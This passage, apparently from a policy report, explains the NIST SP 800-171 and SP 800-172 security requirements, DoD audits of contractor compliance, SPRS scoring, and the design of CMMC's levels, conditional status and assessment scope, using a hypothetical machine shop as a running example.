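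DoD has already published its values for the blanks in Revision 3, according to Summit 7, but it still enforces Revision 2. A DARPA (2026) training presentation from January lists Revision 3 as "not currently implemented" for CMMC. There are two legal reasons for this. First, the deviation from DFARS 7012 kept new contracts from moving to Revision 3 as soon as it came out. Second, the CMMC regulation, as reproduced in the eCFR, incorporates Revision 2 by name and date, so DoD has to amend the regulation through formal rulemaking to replace it. Such rulemaking is expected as standards change, according to the rule's summary in a NIST database of standards.

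Contractors have therefore been working to a document that NIST replaced in 2024. This lets a company spend a year or more preparing for an assessment without the requirements changing partway through. But it also means that NIST's improvements to the standard do not affect defense contractors until DoD acts.

### SP 800-172: assuming that the attacker gets in

NIST issued a draft of SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, in July 2020 and the final version in February 2021. Some accounts trace the document to thefts of naval data from contractors, but it doesn't name any incident. In the final version, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that certain CUI is at greater risk because of the program it belongs to. They define an advanced persistent threat as an adversary that tries repeatedly over a long period,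 adapts to the defenses it meets, and has the expertise and resources to attack in several ways, including hacking, physical intrusion and deception.

The enhanced requirements are for CUI associated with a "critical program" or a "high value asset." NIST lets agencies decide which programs and assets qualify. DoD's definition of a critical program includes programs that significantly increase military capabilities. No category of CUI triggers the enhanced requirements automatically. They bind a company only if an agency puts them in a contract or other agreement, and the agency chooses which ones to include.

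The 2021 edition has 35 requirements, all on top of SP 800-171. CMMC's highest level uses only some of them: McDermott Will & Emery's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program* gives that level a total of 134 requirements, 24 more than SP 800-171 has. Each of the 35 serves at least one of three aims:

- **Penetration-resistant architecture** means designing a system so that an attacker has few ways in and cannot easily move around inside.
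- **Damage-limiting operations** are the daily work of finding intruders quickly and restricting what they can do.
- **Cyber resiliency and survivability** means that the system can keep working during an attack and recover afterward.

The third aim takes SP 800-172 beyond confidentiality. It also covers the integrity and availability of CUI, which SP 800-171 mostly leaves aside.

#### Dual authorization

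Two authorized people must approve a critical or sensitive operation, such as a change to important software. SP 800-171 already requires companies to divide duties between people, but an administrator can still complete many operations alone. With dual authorization, an attacker who steals one administrator's login cannot carry out the protected operations with it. Two employees could still conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the approvers.

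#### Isolation

Companies must isolate systems or components physically, logically or both, using techniques that the agency specifies. The mildest form is logical isolation, in which software keeps CUI apart from other data on shared equipment. In a stronger form, staff view CUI through a remote desktop and cannot transfer files out unless two people approve. The strongest form uses dedicated computers on a physically separate network. A related requirement covers transfers between security domains. To meet it, a company might install hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

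These options differ greatly in cost and in how much they hinder an attacker, so a contract requirement for "isolation" is vague until the agency specifies the technique.

#### A security operations center

A security operations center is a team that watches a company's systems and responds to signs of attack. SP 800-172 requires one, but the agency sets the center's operating hours. NIST notes that some centers run around the clock, and it allows smaller companies to hire an outside firm to provide one. SP 800-172 also requires a response team that the company can deploy within a set time.

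The security team's hours matter because an attacker can choose when to act. If the team works only on weekdays, an attacker has the whole weekend to copy files before anyone looks at an alert.

#### Threat hunting

Threat hunters look for intruders who may have evaded the alarms that ordinary monitoring relies on. They search for traces such as unusual network traffic or altered files. The agency specifies which systems they search and when, which can be on a schedule or after a particular event. Hunting depends on skilled people and good information about how attackers currently work, so SP 800-172 also requires companies to use threat intelligence from outside sources.

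#### Rebuilding from a trusted state

A company must restore chosen systems at set intervals from a copy it knows to be clean. This can remove an intruder without the company first having to detect the compromise, which is often difficult, and it forces an attacker who wants to stay to break in again. Rebuilding does not undo the theft of files the attacker has already copied. The clean copy also needs protection, since an attacker who corrupts it would regain access with every rebuild.

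#### Deception

Companies must use technical or procedural means to mislead attackers. They might plant false login details that raise an alarm when someone tries them, or mix false documents with real ones so that a thief can't trust what they steal. NIST says that a company should coordinate any false information with the agency and limit the risk that authorized users will see it, since an engineer might otherwise build a part from a fake drawing.

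Other requirements include enhanced screening of people with access to CUI, penetration tests by skilled specialists, and checks that important software has not been altered. NIST acknowledges that some requirements may be too difficult or expensive for a company to meet internally, and suggests outside providers for services such as monitoring and threat hunting. Using these providers makes the requirements more practical for a small supplier, but a provider with deep access to many contractors would be an attractive target.

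### The 2026 revision of SP 800-172

NIST published the final public draft of a new edition of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) on September 29, 2025, and later extended the comment period to January 16, 2026. It released the final text (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) on May 13, 2026, with a matching assessment guide. The new edition is called Revision 3, although it directly replaces the original 2021 edition. NIST skipped Revisions 1 and 2 so that the number would match Revision 3 of SP 800-171. An alert from Wiley, *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), mistakenly calls the 2021 edition Revision 2.

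The new edition expands the requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains, and follows the 17-family structure of the newer SP 800-171. DoD had not adopted the new edition for CMMC as of the Wiley alert in mid-May, but Wiley advised contractors to start planning for its requirements.

### The attackers each set assumes

NIST chose the starting baseline for SP 800-171 according to how much harm the disclosure of CUI could do, and the document doesn't describe who might try to steal it. The resulting requirements deal well with common weaknesses such as stolen passwords, forgotten accounts and unencrypted laptops. Criminals exploit these weaknesses, as do skilled attackers when they can, and careless insiders can expose CUI through them.

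SP 800-172 states that the basic and derived requirements in SP 800-171 "are not designed to address the APT," or advanced persistent threat. In its press release, NIST (2021) says slightly more softly that they do not "fully address" such threats. This wording is probably more accurate, because multifactor authentication and good logs make even a state's work harder. But a company that meets all 110 requirements has no basis in NIST's text for claiming that it can keep out a determined state.

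SP 800-172 is designed for that attacker, but meeting its requirements doesn't guarantee keeping the attacker out either. NIST tells companies to rebuild systems regularly on the assumption that, over time, "a percentage of attacks will be successful." Much of the document is therefore about detecting an intrusion, containing it and recovering from it. Early detection may save most of a weapons program's thousands of files, but it helps far less when a single file contains most of the value and the attacker copies it before anyone responds.

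NIST's definition of an advanced persistent threat does not specify a budget, team size or length of time, so it doesn't distinguish between a standard state operation (RAND's OC4) and a top-priority one (OC5). An agency can make the requirements stricter by choosing the values that fill in their blanks, but SP 800-172 provides no way to calculate which values would stop an attacker of a given size.

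The requirements are also weak against physical attack. NIST's definition of the threat includes it, but the 2021 edition adds no requirements in the physical protection family. Unless its contract adds others, a contractor facing a foreign intelligence service therefore has only the physical protection requirements of SP 800-171, the same as a contractor with ordinary CUI.

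## 2017 to 2023: self-reported compliance and what audits found

For almost three years after the December 2017 deadline for meeting SP 800-171, DoD's only evidence that a company met the requirements was usually the company's signature on a contract.

### A signature and a plan

A company that bids for a DoD contract must attest that it complies, or will comply, with SP 800-171, according to *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a report by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG). Before late 2020, signing a contract that contained DFARS 7012 was enough, and the company did not normally have to submit a score or a list of gaps.

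A company could also comply on paper without meeting all 110 requirements, because one of them is to write plans for correcting deficiencies. Such a plan of action and milestones (POA&M) lists unmet requirements, with steps and dates for meeting them. DoD OIG accordingly says contractors must "implement or develop a plan to implement" the requirements. SP 800-171 sets no time limit on these plans, so a company could go without multifactor authentication for years and still claim to comply, as long as it had documented the gap.

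In 2017, DoD chose not to check whether contractors complied with DFARS 7012. It rejected on-site verification at an industry briefing in June, and a September memorandum stated that the clause did not require the government to monitor compliance. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covers both decisions and includes interviews with the officials responsible for particular contracts. One at the Missile Defense Agency believed two contractors complied fully because they had written security plans explaining how they would fix their weaknesses. A Navy lawyer considered a contractor's self-certification sufficient oversight. An Army representative was not familiar with DFARS 7012.

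In November 2018 DoD issued guidance that encouraged on-site assessments, but its contracting offices did not have to follow it. US Transportation Command argued that the clause gave it no access to a contractor's systems until after an incident, and that it had no resources for inspections. Cost was a serious objection, since more than 12,000 companies had DoD contracts worth at least $1 million. The False Claims Act also gave contractors a reason to be honest, but only if they knew they fell short and thought someone might find out.

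### The 2019 audit

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked DoD OIG to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI. The auditors asked DoD's contracting offices which contracts required companies to keep CUI on their own systems, then selected 26 contractors. They had to drop 17 because the offices' information was wrong or out of date, and the contracts had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government systems. DoD OIG concluded that DoD did not know how much CUI its contractors held.

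To the remaining nine companies the auditors added one whose weaknesses they had reported in 2018. One of the ten used government equipment, so the auditors tested the defenses of nine. They interviewed staff, examined settings and premises, and compared vulnerability scans taken months apart. (A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known flaws, such as software that lacks a security update.)

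When the auditors began, none of the nine companies had multifactor authentication fully in place. Two fixed this during the audit. Two companies did not scan their own networks for vulnerabilities, and another six did not fix the ones they found within their own time limits. At one company, a July 2018 scan found 638 vulnerabilities, and 432 of them were still there in September, including 370 that the company's scanning tool rated critical or high. One had been public since December 2015. An official at the company said that keeping a list of unfixed vulnerabilities would take too much effort.

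Some of the other findings are weaker. The auditors counted seven companies' passwords as too short, but SP 800-171 sets no minimum length, and DoD's own 15-character minimum did not apply to contractors. They also faulted companies for leaving idle computers unlocked too long, although SP 800-171 lets each company set the time limit. DoD's chief information officer rejected the recommendation to impose DoD's password and locking rules on contractors, arguing that the CUI rule prohibited it.

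### The 2020 interim rule and the score

DoD OIG had recommended that DoD verify compliance before awarding contracts and during the work. DoD responded on September 29, 2020, with an interim rule that also launched CMMC. From November 30, a company that handled CUI needed a recent assessment on file to win a new contract. Friedman (2020) reported in *DCMA to allow updates on scores for contractor cyber regime compliance* that companies could update their scores later.

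The scores go into the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), which DoD describes as its single repository for assessment results. A company can still have unfinished work, but the clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) now requires it to report its total score, the assessment date, and the date by which it expects to reach 110.

DoD (2020) set out the scoring in its assessment methodology. A company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much DoD thinks the gap matters:

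Score = 110 − (5 × unmet 5-point requirements) − (3 × unmet 3-point requirements) − (unmet 1-point requirements)

A company that met none of the requirements would lose 313 points and score −203. Partial work generally earns no credit, with two exceptions. A company with no multifactor authentication loses 5 points, but one that has it only for remote and privileged users loses 3. A company that does not encrypt CUI where it should loses 5 points, but one that uses encryption without federal validation loses 3. The system security plan has no point value, because a company without one cannot be assessed and gets no score.

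Suppose the machine shop that received the bracket drawing assesses itself and finds five gaps.

**The machine shop's score**

| Finding | Deduction | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 110 |
| No multifactor authentication | 5 | 105 |
| Encryption without federal validation | 3 | 102 |
| No control over where CUI can flow | 1 | 101 |
| Inactive accounts stay open | 1 | 100 |
| Idle computers do not lock | 1 | 99 |

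Someone with one stolen password could log in to the shop's network and send the drawings out, despite the shop's score of 99. Another company could get the same score by missing eleven 1-point requirements while having multifactor authentication and validated encryption. A DoD buyer who sees only the totals cannot tell the two companies apart. DoD also set no minimum score. According to PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news, the department clarified that no score counted as "passing."

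There are three kinds of assessment, and the difference between them is how much the assessor sees.

**Assessments under the DoD methodology**

| Type | Who carries it out | How | DoD's confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The company | Reviews its own security plan, using NIST's assessment guide | Low |
| Medium | DoD | Reviews the plan's explanation of how the company meets each requirement | Medium |
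| High | DoD | Verifies on site or by video that the company has done what the plan describes | High |

DoD's *NIST Requirement Notice* provides for an assessment every three years, or more often if a program is especially sensitive. Most companies needed only a basic assessment. A medium assessment can expose a vague or incomplete plan, but it would probably miss a false plan that was well written.

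### The 2022 audit of research contractors

DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) was a chance to compare companies' scores with their actual security. The auditors selected 15 of 15,187 research contracts, then dropped five of them, mostly for reasons similar to those in 2019. In Federal News Network's *University researchers don't do a good job of protecting military information*, the project manager said the sample included universities, nonprofit research institutions and companies. Because of the pandemic, the auditors worked remotely, using screen sharing to watch staff log in and collecting screenshots of settings.

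**Contractors with each weakness in the two audits**

| Weakness | 2019 (nine tested) | 2022 (ten tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication not enforced | 7 | 4, including weak passwords |
| Passwords too short | 7 | Counted above |
| Vulnerabilities not found or not fixed in time | 8 | 3 |
| CUI on removable media not protected | 6 | 5 |
| Poor settings for locking idle sessions or limiting login attempts | 8 | Not listed |
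| Inactive accounts left open | Not listed | 4 |
| CUI on workstations not encrypted | Not listed | 2 |
| Activity or network traffic not monitored | 3 | 1 |
| Gaps in physical security | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents not tracked, or no response plan | 1 | 1 |

The lower numbers in 2022 do not show that contractors had improved, because the auditors looked at a different kind of contractor and did not visit them.

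CSIS cites this audit as finding all ten contractors in violation of NIST's standards, but that count depends on a disputed reading of SP 800-171. For two of the ten, the only weakness was relying on written policies, without technical controls, to govern USB drives and other removable media. The Navy and DoD's research office argued that SP 800-171 permits this, since NIST writes that organizations "can" use technical and nontechnical controls. If they are right, eight of the ten were in violation.

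All ten contractors had assessed themselves. DoD OIG blacked out their scores in the public version of its report, but it described three as low and placed five others above a common threshold. The auditors found weaknesses at all five higher scorers. One had switched off its firewall's logs and alerts because few people worked on the project and the network administrator trusted them.

These findings suggest that some scores were too high, but they do not prove it. A contractor that scored itself 100 out of a possible 110 had already admitted to some gaps, possibly the same ones the auditors found. To prove that a contractor overstated its score, someone would have to compare its self-assessment with the audit item by item.

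The interim rule also did not apply to older contracts, including all those in the audit. DoD OIG wanted contracting officers to order medium and high assessments for those contracts. The head of DoD's contracting policy office refused, citing the administrative and financial burden, and noted that all ten contractors had already submitted scores. By then, DoD had verified the security of only two of the ten.

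### DIBCAC's assessments

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), a team in the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), conducts High assessments. Its pilot program began in June 2019, according to its own timeline (DIBCAC, 2020). DCMA planned to record results on a scorecard and share them with the military services, so that buyers could weigh the risk before signing a contract.

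John Ellis, who ran the DCMA division responsible, later said that only 25 percent of 300 DIBCAC assessments over several years found a company that met all 110 requirements, Federal News Network reported. This is the largest set of government assessments from the period, and the compliance deadline had passed before the first one.

The 25 percent figure is a pass rate, so it does not measure how far companies had inflated their own scores. A company that gave itself 95 and then received 95 from DIBCAC would be among the 75 percent that failed, even though its self-assessment was accurate. The figure also does not show how badly companies failed, because missing one minor requirement counts the same as missing fifty.

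Ellis suggested extrapolating the figure to the whole defense industry, which is risky. According to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*, the pilot covered some of DoD's "largest contractors," which can afford security teams that a machine shop cannot. That would make 25 percent too optimistic for the industry. But DCMA had told the 2019 auditors that it would choose companies by risk, and if it picked ones it was worried about, 25 percent could be too pessimistic.

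### The weaknesses that kept coming back

DoD OIG's 2023 summary covered five audits published since 2018, which included 29 contractors. One audit, on DoD's AI data and technology, included two contractors. Four of the five audits found contractors with weak authentication, four found vulnerabilities that contractors had missed or left unfixed, and four found unprotected removable media. In all five, contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance.

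DoD OIG also described its reviews of five contractors under investigation for possible fraud. All five had unfixed vulnerabilities, and four did not properly generate or review records of activity on their systems. Investigators already suspected these contractors, so the results are weak evidence about contractors in general.

As of October 2023, 24 of the audits' 116 recommendations remained open, some after four years. Fourteen of those came from an audit that dealt largely with how DoD itself marks CUI and trains people to handle it, so the backlog is better evidence of DoD's slow follow-through than of weaknesses in contractors' networks. DoD OIG now lists two recommendations from the 2019 audit as open, including the disputed one on passwords.

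### Vendor surveys

Surveys by companies that sell compliance products deserve less weight than the government's figures. Respondents choose whether to take part, they describe their own security, and nobody inspects their systems. The vendors also stand to gain if contractors look unprepared.

Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* (2026) reports that 96 percent of contractors were confident that their SPRS score would hold up under scrutiny, but only 29 percent had both a current score and a data platform approved under FedRAMP, the federal cloud program. Kiteworks sells a data platform. A contractor that stores its drawings on its own server does not need a FedRAMP-approved platform, so it could fall outside the 29 percent while complying fully.

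A survey by the compliance firm CyberSheath found that scores reached a record high that year but confidence in their accuracy fell 24 points, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. That is hard to reconcile with Kiteworks' 96 percent. In a third study, covered by MeriTalk, 63 percent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed on the first attempt. Nearly all of them had used a consultant or service provider to prepare, and outside assessment was not yet widely required, so they were probably better prepared than most contractors.

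### How much the audits can prove

None of the government checks gives a reliable rate of noncompliance. In 2019 the auditors put the contracts in random order and took the first contractor that came up for each part of DoD. This favored companies with many contracts, and a small supplier with only one had little chance of selection. The nine contractors they kept held 3,374 contracts, or about 375 each, while the average across all 12,075 contractors was four.

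Even so, the 2019 results are hard to reconcile with widespread compliance. Apart from one company they added deliberately, the auditors tested eight, and all eight lacked full multifactor authentication at the start. If half of all contractors had it, the chance that eight picked at random would all lack it is 1 in 256. This is only a rough guide because the selection was not truly random. But that result would be unlikely to occur by chance unless the selection heavily favored companies with weak security, and large contractors probably have better security than small ones.

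Noncompliance also does not prove that a breach occurred, and DoD OIG did not report that anyone had stolen CUI through the weaknesses it found. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to DoD, but these included stolen laptops and accidental disclosures, and DoD OIG did not compare them with how well each contractor complied. Breaches also depend on whether a skilled attacker targets the company, so one with a score of 40 may avoid a theft that one with a score of 110 suffers. The absence of a reported theft is weak evidence of good security, because a company that never reviews its logs may not notice a theft.

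### Misunderstanding, optimism and deceit

Some companies misunderstood what they had to do. One contractor in the 2019 audit thought that a well-guarded building made multifactor authentication unnecessary. In 2022 a lead researcher kept old accounts open partly because he feared that disabling them would delete their data. The requirements can also be ambiguous. The Navy and DoD OIG disagree about what SP 800-171 requires for a USB drive, so two honest companies with identical networks can easily arrive at different scores. Clearer requirements and training would reduce this confusion, but punishment would not.

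Others were too optimistic about work they had not finished. In May 2017 the auditors found that a missile defense contractor's network lacked multifactor authentication. In November 2018 the contractor was still adding it and expected to finish by the middle of 2019. Another thought full compliance could take up to three more years. While a plan counted as compliance, companies like these could claim to comply without lying. The 2020 scoring method made this harder, because a company generally gets no points for a requirement it has not yet met. But the company still decides for itself when the work is done, so an outside check is the more reliable remedy.

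A company is deceitful only if it knows its claim is false, and the auditors did not try to establish what companies knew. In 2019 one small contractor's system administrator acknowledged that the contract required SP 800-171 but said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. He knew about the gap, but that is not fraud if the company disclosed it or never claimed to meet the requirement. The five fraud investigations that DoD OIG supported were all still under way in late 2023, so they had not yet established whether any company knowingly made a false claim.

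The SPRS score made deceit easier to prove. It is hard to show that a company lied when it made only a general promise to comply, or to plan to comply. If a company reports a score of 110 while its managers know that it has no multifactor authentication, it has made a specific false statement on a recorded date. In October 2021, the Justice Department launched an initiative to use the False Claims Act against such statements. Under the Act, the company could owe three times the government's loss plus, as of 2023, up to $27,018 per false claim.

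## 2019 to 2025: the design of CMMC and its three levels

DoD announced CMMC in 2019 so that it would no longer have to rely on contractors' own claims about their security. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 also directed DoD to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. The first version of CMMC did much more than check whether companies met SP 800-171. Contractors objected, and in 2021 DoD replaced it with a simpler design, which first appeared in contracts in November 2025.

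### Version 1: five levels and 171 practices

The Department of Defense (DoD) published version 1.0 of its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* on January 30, 2020. It lists 171 "practices," or security requirements, at five cumulative levels. Of these, 110 came from SP 800-171 and 15 from an early draft of SP 800-172. The other 46 came from other standards and from suggestions by industry and DoD staff.

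**The five levels of CMMC version 1**

| Level | Total practices | Process maturity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | None assessed | Protect FCI |
| 2 | 72 | Written policies and practices | Step toward protecting CUI |
| 3 | 130 | A plan with resources behind it | Protect CUI |
| 4 | 156 | Regular reviews of whether the practices work | Protect CUI against advanced persistent threats |
| 5 | 171 | One standard approach across the company | Same as Level 4, with more sophisticated defenses |

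Process maturity is how far a company has made a security activity routine. The idea was that a company under stress is more likely to keep up a well-established activity. A company needed both the practices and the maturity for a level, and it would be certified at the lower of the two levels it reached. A company with all 130 practices for Level 3, but no plan or budget for keeping them up, would have received Level 2.

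A company that handled CUI needed Level 3, which had 20 practices beyond SP 800-171. Some of them filled real gaps. The machine shop would have had to make and test backups, filter spam, and guard against forged email. It would also have needed a written policy for every area of security, which Revision 2 of SP 800-171 only assumes companies have.

All contractors, including those that held only FCI, needed certification from an outside assessor, according to a legal note on JD Supra. DoD said its supply base had more than 300,000 companies. Ellen Lord, then DoD's top buyer, said every DoD contract would include some level of CMMC by October 2025, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases interim cybersecurity rule* (2020).

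### What the 2021 redesign removed

The interim rule that launched CMMC took effect on November 30, 2020, and DoD began an internal review four months later. GAO reports that contractors worried about the framework's complexity, number of requirements and cost, above all the cost of outside assessments. Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry. One goal of the review was to manage small businesses' costs, according to GovWin's *The Pentagon’s Revised Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program*.

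Version 1 had barely started by then. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that GAO had found that no acquisition in fiscal 2021 included CMMC as a contract requirement. The complaints were therefore mostly about expected costs, and nobody had evidence of how well the five levels would work in practice.

DoD announced the redesign, CMMC 2.0, on November 4, 2021. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021), a Federal Register notice, lists the changes. DoD dropped Levels 2 and 4 and renumbered the other three. It removed every practice unique to CMMC and all the maturity processes. Companies with only FCI could assess themselves, as could some companies with CUI. DoD also planned to let companies leave some requirements unmet for a limited time and to waive CMMC in selected cases.

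Without the extra practices, the two lower levels of CMMC only checked compliance with requirements that already applied to contractors. Only the new Level 3 added requirements, which DoD took from SP 800-172. The lower levels became easier to defend, since a company that objected to the 110 requirements was objecting to a contract it had already signed. But the change also removed the requirements for backups and written policies. The return of self-assessment was a bigger concession, because DoD had created CMMC to move away from it.

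The notice also suspended the CMMC pilots and said DoD would not approve CMMC requirements in solicitations until new rules were in effect, which took four years. Meanwhile, DoD continued to rely on DFARS 7012, self-reported scores and a small number of government assessments.

### The three levels

Two rules put the new design into effect. The first, 32 CFR Part 170, sets out the program. DoD published it on October 15, 2024, and it took effect that December. The second adds CMMC to DoD's acquisition regulations and took effect on November 10, 2025. *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025), an alert from the law firm Cooley, describes the second rule's two clauses. DFARS 252.204-7025 goes into solicitations and makes the required CMMC status a condition of eligibility for the contract. DFARS 252.204-7021 goes into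 the contract itself and, according to Mondaq, requires the company to keep that status current for every system on which it handles FCI or CUI for the contract.

According to the vendor Knox Systems, DoD did not amend Part 170 when it suspended mandatory outside assessment in July 2026. The regulation, listed in the eCFR as *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), still provides for the following levels.

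**CMMC levels under 32 CFR Part 170**

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor | Assessment | Affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The company | Every year | Every year |
| 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The company | Every three years | Every year |
| 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | 110 | A C3PAO, a private firm authorized to certify contractors | Every three years | Every year |
| 3 | CUI in DoD's most critical programs | 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | A C3PAO for the 110, then DIBCAC for the 24 | Every three years for each | Every year for each |

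Level 1's 15 requirements cover the same content as version 1's 17 practices, divided differently. The 2021 notice proposed a self-assessment every year at Level 2, but the final rule requires one every three years. According to GAO, DoD estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

The DoD program manager chooses the level for each contract and, for Level 2, which of its two forms applies. Under Part 170, the manager is to consider how critical the work is, how likely the information is to be stolen, and what harm poor security could do. According to GAO, a company with defense-related CUI must have an outside assessment. Part 170 contains no such automatic rule, so two managers whose contracts involve similar drawings could in principle choose differently.

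DoD expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need certification from a C3PAO, according to its Federal Register notice of the final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). DIBCAC, DoD's own team, had assessed only 357 companies and other organizations by then. DoD would have needed a far larger team to do the assessments itself.

#### What Level 3 adds

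NIST left blanks in SP 800-172 for agencies to fill in, and DoD set its values in Part 170. The security operations center must run around the clock, though some staff can be remote or on call. The incident response team must be able to deploy within 24 hours, and the company must run penetration tests at least once a year. For isolation, DoD accepts "physical isolation techniques or logical isolation techniques or both." A company can therefore meet that requirement by using software to separate data on shared equipment, the least strict option NIST describes.

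DoD left 11 of the 35 enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 out of Level 3, including dual authorization, regular rebuilding from a trusted state, deception, and enhanced screening of staff. Level 3 is therefore a good deal weaker than the full set.

#### Subcontractors

A subcontractor that handles only FCI needs Level 1. One that handles CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or a C3PAO's certification if the main contract requires Level 2 (C3PAO) or Level 3. Level 3 does not automatically apply to subcontractors, although DoD can give different instructions for a particular contract. If the landing gear were part of a Level 3 program, the large contractor would have to meet Level 3's enhanced requirements, but the machine shop with the bracket drawing would need only Level 2, which would make the shop the better target for an attacker who wanted that drawing.

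#### The annual affirmation

After each assessment, and every year after that, a senior company official must affirm in SPRS that the company "has implemented and will maintain implementation of" all the requirements for its status. The entry includes the official's name, title and contact details. At Level 3, the company affirms Levels 2 and 3 separately. A company without a current affirmation is not eligible for contracts that require the status.

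The affirmation covers the years between assessments, when a company might replace its firewall or hire a new IT provider. It is still only the company's word, but it gives a particular executive a reason to ask whether the controls are working before signing it, and it makes it harder for the company to blame a false claim on a junior employee.

DoD can also send in DIBCAC if it has reason to doubt a company's status. DIBCAC's result overrides the earlier one, even if a C3PAO issued it. The company must keep the evidence from its assessment for six years. After an outside assessment, it must also record a hash of each evidence file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

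### Conditional status and the shop that scored 99

Under the older rules, a company could keep a requirement on a POA&M, its list of planned fixes, for years. Inside Cybersecurity reported that CMMC 2.0 introduced such plans to the certification program, but Part 170 limits them strictly. Level 1 does not allow them at all. At Level 2, a company that meets all 110 requirements receives final status. A company that falls short can receive conditional status, which is enough to win a contract, if it meets three conditions:

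- Its score divided by 110 is at least 0.8, which means a score of 88 or more.
- Every unmet requirement is worth only one point. The one exception is encryption that works but lacks federal validation, which costs three points.
- None of the unmet requirements is on a list of six that must always be in place. These are the system security plan, control of connections to outside systems, control of what the company posts publicly, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of keys and similar devices.

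Under the point values in the eCFR, 51 of the 110 requirements are worth one point, and five of those are on the list of six. A company can therefore postpone any of the other 46 one-point requirements, plus validated encryption, but it must meet the remaining 63 before it can receive any status. It can leave at most 22 requirements open at once, because with 23 its score would fall below 88.

The machine shop scored 99, or 90 percent, so it easily meets the first condition. Four of its five gaps could stay open: the unvalidated encryption, the missing control over where CUI can flow, the inactive accounts, and the idle computers that do not lock. But the fifth gap, multifactor authentication, is worth five points, so the shop gets no status and cannot win a contract that requires Level 2.

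Suppose the shop then adds multifactor authentication for administrators and remote users only. Its score rises to 101, but it still can't receive conditional status, because it loses three points for the partial gap and the exception for three-point gaps covers only encryption. Once everyone who needs multifactor authentication has it, the score is 104 and the shop is eligible. A company that scored 99 because of eleven one-point gaps could have received conditional status immediately, as long as none of the eleven was on the list.

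The shop then has 180 days to fix the other four gaps and pass a second assessment that covers only those requirements. A C3PAO does the second assessment if it did the first, while a company that assessed itself checks its own fixes. If the shop misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, DoD can use the normal contract remedies, and the shop cannot win new work at that level with that system until it earns a new status.

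Part 170 also has two exceptions that do not count as gaps. A "temporary deficiency" is a fixable problem that arises after a company has put a control in place. For example, a security update may replace a validated version of an encryption product with one that has not been validated yet. The assessor counts the requirement as met if the company is tracking the problem and making progress. An "enduring exception" covers equipment that cannot feasibly be made compliant, such as some test equipment, if the security plan describes it. Both exceptions are sensible. Without the first, for example, a company might have to leave a known flaw unpatched to keep its certificate. But a temporary deficiency has no fixed deadline, so a lenient assessor could let one go on for a long time.

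Level 3 also has a conditional status. To qualify, a company must first meet all 110 Level 2 requirements, then at least 20 of the 24 enhanced ones. Seven of the 24 must be in place from the start, including the security operations center and the response team. Isolation, penetration testing and threat hunting are not among the seven, so a company could hold critical CUI for up to 180 days without one of them.

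### What an assessment covers

A score applies only to the assessment scope, the set of systems, people and places that the assessment covers. The company defines the scope before a Level 2 assessment by sorting its equipment into categories. Suppose the machine shop has a server, 20 desktop computers and a milling machine, all on one network.

The shop starts with the systems that hold CUI. It traces the bracket drawing from the customer's portal to the server and to the two desktops where programmers open it. The assessor checks these three machines against all 110 requirements. The shop then identifies the systems that protect them, such as the firewall and the software that collects logs. The assessor checks these systems only against the requirements relevant to what they do.

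The other 18 desktops could hold the drawing, because they are on the same network, but company policy forbids it. Part 170 calls them "contractor risk managed assets." The shop lists them in its inventory, security plan and network diagram. If the documents are good enough, the assessor does no more. If something raises doubts, the assessor can make a limited check, which must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost.

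The milling machine is a specialized asset, a category for equipment that can handle CUI but that a company cannot fully secure. The category also includes test equipment and property lent by the government. The shop has to document in its security plan how it manages the risk, and the assessor reads that part of the plan but does not test the machine against the other requirements.

Finally, the shop considers its outside service providers:

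- If a cloud provider stores the drawings, its service must meet the same FedRAMP baseline as under DFARS 7012.
- If another kind of provider, such as an IT support firm, handles the drawings on its own equipment, its services become part of the shop's assessment.
- If a provider holds only security data, such as logs or passwords, the assessor treats its services like the shop's own protective systems.
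- A provider that handles neither CUI nor security data does not count as an outside service provider under CMMC.

This approach keeps assessments affordable but leaves some obvious routes for an attacker. An intruder who takes over one of the 18 office desktops is already on the same network as the server, and the assessor may never have looked at that desktop. The milling machine gets even less scrutiny, though it holds instructions derived from the drawing. Level 3 is stricter, because the assessor checks both kinds of equipment against all 24 enhanced requirements and makes a limited check against the 110.

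#### How an enclave shrinks the scope

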